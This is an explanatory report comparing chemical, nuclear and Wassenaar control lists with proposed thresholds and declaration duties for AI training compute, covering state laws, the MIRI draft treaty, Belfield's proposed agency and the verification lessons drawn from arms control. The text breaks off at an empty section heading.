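# Chemical, nuclear and Wassenaar control lists as models for declaring AI compute

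## Control lists, declarations and AI compute

A control list is an official list of sensitive materials, goods or technologies. Anyone who makes, holds or sells a listed item must report it, apply for a licence or do without it. States keep shared lists for chemicals that can serve as weapons (under the Chemical Weapons Convention), for nuclear materials and equipment (in the Nuclear Suppliers Group), and for conventional arms and advanced technology (in the Wassenaar Arrangement). Researchers are now discussing something similar for AI compute, the computing power used to build and run AI models. If states agreed to report AI compute to one another, they would have to decide which chips, clusters and training runs to include. The older regimes have dealt with similar questions for decades and have not all answered them the same way.

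### What there is to report

A chip, in this context, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at the same time; Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one computation. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The software passes data through the model, measures how far the output misses the target, adjusts the model's numerical settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps for weeks or months. Afterward, the same cluster can start another training run or operate the finished model for users, which engineers call inference.

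The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP is a total. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. An H100 can reach about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that 10,000 of them run for 90 days (about $7.8 \times 10^6$ seconds) at 40% of that peak, since real programs never keep a chip fully busy. The training compute is then

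$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations, so a rule that counts FLOP treats the two cases alike, unlike a rule that counts chips. An inspector can also visit the building that houses a cluster, but a finished training run leaves the chips looking much as they did before.

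Proposals for declaring AI compute cover only some chips. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only "large-scale" compute use, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They chose this scope so that oversight would leave smaller activities alone. This research definition is much too loose for a legal duty, because a state would need to know the exact number of chips and months.

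*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives reasons to start from compute rather than from the models themselves. Outsiders cannot yet reliably check the inner workings of a model, and often its developers can't either. Hardware is easier to check because frontier models need huge amounts of it, housed in large buildings that use a lot of power. It also can't be copied like data or code, and its capacity can be expressed in numbers. Few companies have enough of it, and the Board estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

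These arguments are stronger for chips and clusters than for training runs because, as the Board points out, a developer can rent capacity in another country as a workaround. Even a cluster's location and size may reveal other strategic information, so a state that could easily count its chips might still refuse to tell a rival the number.

### The three regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a legally binding treaty with more than 190 member states, opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires each member to send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose Technical Secretariat also sends out the inspectors. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules, and according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, the verification rules are stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk.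 The duty to declare extends well into ordinary industry, and states have declared thousands of plant sites that make organic chemicals not listed in any schedule.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India, which is not a nuclear-weapon state under the nuclear treaties, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The explosion showed that technology supplied for peaceful use could be put to other uses. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the following year. They and the governments that joined them published guidelines in 1978, with a trigger list of nuclear items whose export requires international safeguards in the receiving country. By its own account, the group was then inactive until 1991 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). In the meantime, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted dual-use items (items with both civilian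 and weapons uses) and used them to build items on the trigger list. The group added a dual-use list in 1992, and its membership reached 48 governments in 2013. The guidelines are not legally binding; each member applies them through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. Members share information about buyers of concern. They also notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export, so that another supplier does not approve the same sale without first consulting the member that refused it.

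The Wassenaar Arrangement was established in 1996 to succeed CoCom, the committee through which Western states had restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Russia was nonetheless a founding member, and India became the 42nd member in 2017. Wassenaar, too, is non-binding. Its members agree on a munitions list and a list of dual-use goods and technologies, many of them defined by technical performance, and each state writes the lists into its own export rules. Members inform one another about arms transfers and certain dual-use exports to countries outside the arrangement. A small secretariat in Vienna supports them, but there are no inspectors.

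Membership matters for any comparison with AI. China and the United States both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China is not in Wassenaar. Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, is in none of the three.

### Declaring at home and licensing at the border

The Convention differs from the two supplier groups in scope as well as legal force. It obliges a state to report activities on its own territory to an international body, whether or not the state exports anything. The supplier groups deal with exports, so a member that builds an enrichment plant for itself, with its own equipment, does not have to report it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

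Under an export list for AI chips, authorities would learn of many chips once, when they leave the country of manufacture, but not how the buyer connects them or what they compute. A company that assembles a cluster from chips already in the country and trains a model on it exports nothing, so the supplier-group design would not capture that activity. Listing AI chips as Wassenaar lists computers is therefore a different proposal from declaring AI compute as the Convention has states declare chemical plants, even if both used the same technical definition of a chip.

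Listing an item can lead to four kinds of control. A declaration is a report that a state must make to an international body or to other states. An inspection is a visit, or a technical substitute for one, that checks the report. An export licence is permission from a national government to send an item abroad. A prohibition bans the item or activity, or any amount above a ceiling. Regimes combine these controls differently. Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous tier, are subject to all four, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them. A plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals in bulk must be declared and may be inspected, but its products are not prohibited. Items listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group require an export licence, which the group stresses is rarely refused. However, a licence to export a trigger-list item to a state without nuclear weapons depends on that state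 accepting International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors for all its nuclear activities. The export rule therefore depends on a separate system of declarations and inspections, which does not exist for AI.

AI policy has so far used the export licence most. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but has allowed some sales under licence, such as Nvidia's H200. Proposals for declarations tend to require more than a declaration. In the scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the compute would check for that notification before granting access. Because the work could not start without it, the notification is already close to a domestic licence,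 and the Board notes that the scheme could support a licensing system for developers.

The analogy is least developed for inspection. Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to check both that the declared uses of compute are what the state claims and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They examine security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and power meters and other sensors, along with whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human sources need little preparation, but how well they work is unclear. They judge that the technical methods will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances a good deal. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach the start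 of large-scale production, to it being impossible. A declaration of AI compute might therefore come into force well before anyone could check it properly.

### What a list has to specify

Seven design features determine what a list covers. They are partly independent, so a drafter could take one from the chemical schedules and another from Wassenaar.

| Design feature | In the existing regimes | For AI compute |
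|---|---|---|
| Hazard tiers | The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous | Whether some chips, clusters or runs deserve stricter duties than others |
| Quantity thresholds | Amounts above a declaration threshold bring a report; a higher inspection threshold can bring visits | How many chips, or how much training compute, bring a duty |
| Purpose tests | The trigger list covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for work with special fissionable material | Whether a chip counts as an AI chip by its design or by its use |
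| Performance parameters | Wassenaar lists computers by speed | Which speed, measured on which number format |
| Counting rules | Rules for adding up amounts across plants or processors | When two data centres form one cluster, or two runs produce one model |
| Residual rules | Bans and licence duties for unlisted items with a prohibited or suspicious purpose | What happens to a chip or training method that no list foresaw |
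| Amendment procedures | Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopt changes by consensus; the Convention has treaty procedures | How quickly a threshold can follow the technology |

Control lists may be amended too slowly to keep up with AI compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the compute used to train frontier models doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that pace the largest training runs grow sixteenfold in two years, and a threshold that caught a handful of them when negotiators chose it would catch many more by the time a treaty entered into force. Chemical thresholds do not become outdated in this way, because a tonne of a nerve-agent precursor is as dangerous now as it was in 1997.

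### The state of international talks

As of 4 December 2026, no publicly reported international agreement requires any state to declare AI compute. The existing numerical compute thresholds are in domestic rules and in draft agreements that no state has adopted.

The United States and China have come closest to a formal exchange on AI, but their talks do not cover declarations of compute. In May 2026, after President Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). At their September summit the two governments established the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The official wording from both capitals, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provides for an exchange of views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, which the American text calls "super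 intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It does not mention chips, data centres or training runs. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, points out that the agreement also left open which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the incident channel was still not working and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi then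 met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Two other arrangements from these months cover AI but are not compute declarations. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, is a political statement on securing AI supply chains. Its signatories, which do not include China, promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, which makes it closer to a supplier group than to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The second arrangement is a voluntary accord between the White House and US AI companies, with no other government involved. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to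 hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first need to require big AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying the other side. A duty to declare compute has the same two prerequisites. Each government would need companies to report the size of their training runs before it could pass that information on, and the two governments would have to agree on the size above which a run must be declared.

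## Compute thresholds in laws and draft agreements

Legislatures have already set the sizes of training run at which companies take on legal duties, but no foreign government receives the companies' reports. Researchers have also proposed thresholds for an agreement between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with present methods could cause human extinction. The thresholds below are as of December 2026.

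| Instrument | Object counted | Threshold | Duty | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of a general-purpose model | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notify within two weeks; extra safety duties | European Commission | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute of a model | $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report at release; report serious incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | In force |
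| New York RAISE Act | Training compute of a model | $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report at release | The public | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute of a model | $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report at release; report serious incidents | The public; attorney general and emergency agency | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute of a model | $10^{26}$ operations ($10^{23}$ for mainly biological data) | Report training plans, security and test results | US federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
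| US Executive Order 14110 | Speed of a cluster | $10^{20}$ operations per second | Report existence, location and capacity | US federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| MIRI draft | Training run | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report in advance and obtain approval | New international technical body | Draft; no state has adopted it |
| MIRI draft | Training run | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned | None | Draft |
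| MIRI draft | Further training of a finished model | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned | None | Draft |
| MIRI draft | Cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Register and keep in a declared facility | New international technical body | Draft |

The highest reporting threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s in the earlier example used about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A company offering the resulting model in Europe would have to notify the Commission. It would have no obligations under the three state laws, but the MIRI draft would have banned the run, which is thirty times over that draft's limit.

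### What the laws ask companies to report

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so they can know this early enough that the notice is due before the run has finished. Among the laws now in force, this requirement is the closest to a declaration of a training run.

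California uses a compute threshold to decide which companies its law covers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, but it need not state the training compute. Developers need not publish this report for a model they use only internally, although the largest must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A Californian official could infer from a published report that a training run had passed $10^{26}$ operations, but would not learn by how much, where it took place or how many chips it used.

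SB 53 has a second tier for developers with annual revenues above 500 million dollars, who must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The revenue threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the statute that they may one day build dangerous models too.

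New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above 100 million dollars. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models made from these by knowledge distillation, if the compute cost more than 5 million dollars. Distillation means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one or its output. This gives the smaller model similar abilities for much less compute, so a threshold on training compute alone would usually miss it.

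New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, bringing it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that revenue replaced compute in the definition of a "large" developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives a definition of a frontier model that uses the $10^{26}$ figure and does not mention cost. Companies that only host or use other developers' models are exempt, so owning a huge cluster does not by itself create a duty.

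Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July (Illinois State Association of Counties, *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's compute threshold mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's attorney general and emergency agency within 72 hours. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens with the same words as California's. New York's governor had made her approval of that state's Act conditional on amendments that moved it toward the Californian model, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The three states seem to have borrowed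 the $10^{26}$ threshold from one another and from the federal order, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

President Biden's order of October 2023 required more of the information that a compute declaration would contain. A company training a model above the threshold had to tell the federal government about its current and planned training, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This follows the principle behind the chemical schedules, which set lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. No other law in the table sets a lower compute threshold for a more dangerous kind of training.

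The order also required anyone who acquired or held a cluster with a theoretical peak above $10^{20}$ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, to report its location and total computing power. Running at 40% of that peak, a cluster would reach $10^{26}$ operations in about 29 days, so the order's two reporting thresholds were roughly matched. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the four laws in the table requires a company to report a cluster because of its size.

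### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades, so their reporting rule is closer to a licence than a declaration. Before a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a state would have to report the planned compute and give a new technical body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The body could grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

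*Article IV*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a different version of the rule. If the international agency doesn't reply within 30 days, that counts as approval unless it asks for more time. The agency also keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas in the version by Scher and colleagues it passes that information to the United States and China. Other states would probably prefer confidentiality, but Washington and Beijing would then have less information to check a rival's reports for themselves.

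The duty for clusters would apply whether or not anyone is training a model. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Each state would also send the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and permission. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

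Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the START I nuclear treaty, under which the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic arms, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities. Civilian chemical plants, which states also declare under the Convention, are a closer parallel to data centres than those facilities are. The facilities had made banned weapons and most have been verifiably destroyed, while a declared data centre would mostly carry on with lawful work under supervision.

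#### Why these numbers

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. However, nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and afterwards a dangerous model would already exist, whereas developers can estimate compute in advance. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, and gives this uncertainty as a reason to set the limit low.

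The ban begins at $10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly below the compute used for two strong models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about $5 \times 10^{24}$). MIRI did not regard even the larger frontier models of the time as dangerous in the relevant sense, but wanted a margin for better training methods. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and it imagined the agreement taking effect in one or two years. After two years at that rate, a run at the limit would match one of about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with 2025 methods. That is more than either model used, so the margin would be gone by the time the ban began.

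The draft limits post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, to $10^{23}$ FLOP because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and many of them are free to download. Because no treaty could recall those copies, the draft lets people keep using them and bans only large modifications.

The lowest threshold, $10^{22}$ FLOP, is meant to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident. Models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring runs just above the threshold would also let the technical body see how fast training methods were improving despite the agreement.

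*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the threshold of 16 H100s by how long such a cluster would take to reach the other limits. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 of these chips need 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$. They cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. According to the same source, data centres with 10,000 chips should be relatively easy to find and those with fewer than 100 difficult, while the difficulty at 1,000 is uncertain. MIRI concedes that 16 chips are probably too few to monitor reliably. A lower threshold would be even harder to enforce.

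On these figures, the register could miss some clusters capable of breaking the training limits. A cluster of 16 H100s, too small to require registration, could reach $10^{23}$ FLOP in 73 days and so break the post-training ban. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the $10^{24}$ limit in 12 days. The draft relies on whistleblowers, sales records and intelligence to find such clusters. It also allows the registration threshold to change, and the notes mention 8 H100s as a possible later value.

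The notes also describe a staged alternative, in which states would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 within the next thirty, and smaller ones later. The duty to declare could then expand as inspectors became able to check more, although a state could use the delay to hide chips. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect.

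#### The objection that the cluster limit is too low

One commenter on the proposal argued that a limit of 16 chips is needlessly strict. The largest training runs had used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s, each running at half its peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, would need almost 2,000 years to repeat one. The limit could be 64 chips if the aim were to make such a run take about 50 years, even after a tenfold improvement in training methods.

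The commenter's arithmetic is correct, but the commenter wants to keep small clusters from reproducing the largest existing models, while the draft is meant to keep them below a ceiling 500 times lower. Someone who accepts that ceiling has little reason to accept 64 chips, which could reach it in six months on the assumptions in the MIRI notes. The tenfold allowance is also small for a 50-year period, because methods improving threefold a year would use it up in a little over two years.

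The threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues has the same problem. If training methods kept improving at that rate, the cluster size that inspectors had to watch would also shrink threefold each year, from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, since neither 16 nor 64 would be a stable limit otherwise. Scher and colleagues call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea.

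### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national laws that would first require companies to notify governments of their largest training runs, and later perhaps to obtain approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop common standards, check that states met them and help spread the benefits of AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would be barred from exporting large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. This agreement follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on international safeguards.

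Belfield puts all the national compute thresholds at around $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the EU's is ten times lower and could cover considerably more models. The export rule would need definitions of "large quantities" and "state-of-the-art" that a customs officer could apply. Its scope would be narrow in any case, since the most advanced AI chips are, according to Belfield, less than 1% of high-end chips.

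Enforcement would begin with a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration is a good argument that suppliers could track new chips, but it does not help much with tracking training runs, which the buyers carry out.

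Belfield and the MIRI researchers disagree about how much old chips matter. Belfield argues that nobody can stockpile for long, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive and a country cut off from supplies falls behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues reply to a similar argument that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world total. They differ partly because they have different goals. Belfield is concerned with whether a country can match the leading companies. A country with only old chips may be unable to do that and still have more than enough of them for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

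The same difference in goals affects whether compute thresholds should rise or fall. Belfield expects national thresholds to rise so that they continue to cover only a few frontier systems. But thresholds meant to keep every model below a fixed level of ability have to fall as training methods improve.

MIRI and Belfield also differ on membership. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China each a veto from the outset. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely, because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fears of espionage. China could then see the chip agreement as a continuation of those controls, although it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. Belfield also expects some smuggling, and resentment from states that want chips but lack the required regulation.

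### Earlier comparisons with nuclear and chemical agreements

Nuclear history gives some support to starting with a limited declaration. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how states check nuclear agreements and asked whether similar methods could work for AI training on thousands of specialised chips. Baker was cautiously optimistic, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states had managed in checking nuclear agreements. The preparations include developing inspection methods that protect commercial and state secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete system that governments could quickly strengthen. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and international inspections of civilian nuclear sites began with research reactors alone.

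Under some of those weaker systems, inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. A register of AI clusters could fail in the same way. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Concerns about secrecy need not stop states from declaring locations. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker warns, however, that governments may accept less intrusion for AI while they give its risks a lower priority.

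Baker writes mainly about checking compliance and only briefly about designing a list. Baker gives a compute threshold as one example of how an agreement could identify high-risk training runs, and advises updating it so that it still covers dangerous work as that work comes to need less compute.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the OPCW, Wassenaar and the Biological Weapons Convention. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical staff who can keep up with a fast-moving field, and benefits that persuade states to join. It contrasts the OPCW, which can send inspectors at short notice, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification and failed to detect a Soviet programme that employed over 50,000 people.

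Wasil and colleagues examined each arrangement's purpose, powers, governance and cases of non-compliance, which left little room for what a regime lists and where it sets its thresholds. They describe the OPCW's inspections and voting rules but not the three schedules of chemicals or their quantity thresholds. They mention Wassenaar's two control lists mainly to show that Russia could obstruct updates because every change requires consensus, so other members had to introduce controls outside the arrangement.

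## Chemical schedules: tiers by danger, civilian use and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention controls a chemical more strictly if it is more useful for weapons and less useful for anything else. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, is in Schedule 1. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers need large amounts of it to make plastics. In its guidance on inspections, the UK government (2016) says the schedules roughly sort chemicals by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. States that wanted similar tiers for AI compute would have to judge both how dangerous a chip or training run is and how much ordinary work depends on it.

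### How states assign a chemical to a schedule

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the treaty's schedules, begins with guidelines for deciding which chemicals to list. A chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It is also a candidate if it otherwise poses a "high risk" to the Convention's purpose because it closely resembles a chemical already in the schedule, is poisonous enough to serve as a weapon, or can be turned into a Schedule 1 chemical in one final production step. States also consider whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes.

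Schedule 2 requires only a "significant" risk. It lists a few poisons, but most entries are precursors, the ingredients of the final agent. A typical entry is thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and dyes and can be turned into sulfur mustard in one step. Schedule 2 chemicals should not be ones that industry makes in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in such quantities.

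States must take the guidelines' criteria into account, but the annex gives no figure for toxicity or for a "large" quantity, and a chemical with some peaceful use can still end up in Schedule 1. Saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish, is useful in medical diagnostics, but the drafters left it in Schedule 1, the strictest tier, and wrote an exception for this small legitimate use. According to the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, states may send each other up to 5 milligrams of it for medical purposes without the 30 days' notice that other Schedule 1 transfers require.

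One entry can cover a family of chemicals that differ only in their side chains, so a producer cannot avoid the list by swapping one listed side chain for another. The schedules determine only what states must report and open to inspection. Any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed.

### Plants that could make something else

A fourth tier, below the three schedules, has no list of chemicals. It covers what the Convention calls "other chemical production facilities", which are sites that synthesise more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or that have a plant making more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Many nerve and blister agents contain these elements, so a plant that already handles them is closer to being able to make a weapon. Sites that make only explosives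 or only hydrocarbons are exempt, according to the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. According to the British guidance, the rest are included because of their "versatile production capabilities".

A tier of this kind grows with the industry even when its thresholds stay the same. India had 415 declared sites in 2007 and 680 in 2023, according to the yearly counts in *Declarations*, published by its national authority for the Convention (NACWC). This fourth tier accounts for 242 of the 265 additional sites, while the number of Schedule 1 sites rose from one to two.

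### The thresholds

The Schedule 2 figures below come from another copy of the treaty text, the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and those for Schedule 3 come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. All amounts are per year unless the table gives another period.

| Tier | Activity | Declare above | Inspect above | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
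| Schedule 1, a state's single small-scale facility | Production for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | Any amount | Any amount | 1 tonne for the whole state, held at any time or acquired in a year |
| Schedule 1, one further facility for protective purposes | Production | Any amount | Any amount | 10 kg |
| Schedule 1, other facilities for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Production | 100 g | 100 g | 10 kg each |
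| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | None |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | None |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | None |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |
| Other facilities, unlisted organic chemicals | Production at the site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |
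| Other facilities, one unlisted chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production in a plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |

Within Schedule 2, the thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and they are lower for chemicals that could do harm in smaller amounts. The asterisk in part A marks BZ, a drug that incapacitates people. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that handles American companies' declarations, lists the rest of part A as PFIB, a toxic gas, and Amiton, a former pesticide. Part B contains the precursors.

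A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to exceed it in the next year, so a company can't leave the system by pausing production for a year. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the next one count. Diluted chemicals mostly fall outside the rules. The Indian authority gives concentration cut-offs of 1% for Schedule 2 part A and 30% for Schedule 2 part B and Schedule 3.

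The annex limits equipment as well as output for Schedule 1 chemicals. At a state's single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined capacity of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. An inspector can measure a vessel on the spot but has to reconstruct a year's output from records. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on undeclared clusters similarly restricts what someone could produce between visits.

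### Why the inspection threshold is higher

The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025). The annex doesn't explain the factor of ten, but its practical advantages are fairly clear.

A declaration requires some paperwork from a company, while a Schedule 2 inspection can occupy a team from The Hague for four days. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites, of which 229 were above the inspection threshold. Setting the inspection threshold higher than the declaration threshold therefore spared inspectors from visiting about half of the sites, which still had to be declared.

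A lower declaration threshold also makes evasion harder. Suppose producers of a part B precursor had to report only above 10 tonnes a year, the level at which inspections begin. Two plants making 9 tonnes each could then produce 18 tonnes a year without appearing in a site declaration. With the declaration threshold at 1 tonne, a state would need 18 separate sites to do the same legally. Otherwise it would have to breach the treaty by filing a false report or none. The lower threshold also lets the OPCW track a small plant's growth before it becomes large enough to inspect.

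Setting the inspection threshold above the declaration threshold reduces the number of inspections only if some sites fall between the two. For Schedule 3 the inspection threshold is almost seven times the declaration threshold, but 374 of the 400 declarable sites exceed it, presumably because plants that make bulk chemicals tend to be large. Someone choosing thresholds for AI clusters would first need to know the distribution of cluster sizes. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a rule requiring declaration above 1,000 H100-equivalents and inspection above 10,000 would exempt most declared clusters from inspection or hardly any.

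### What a state reports

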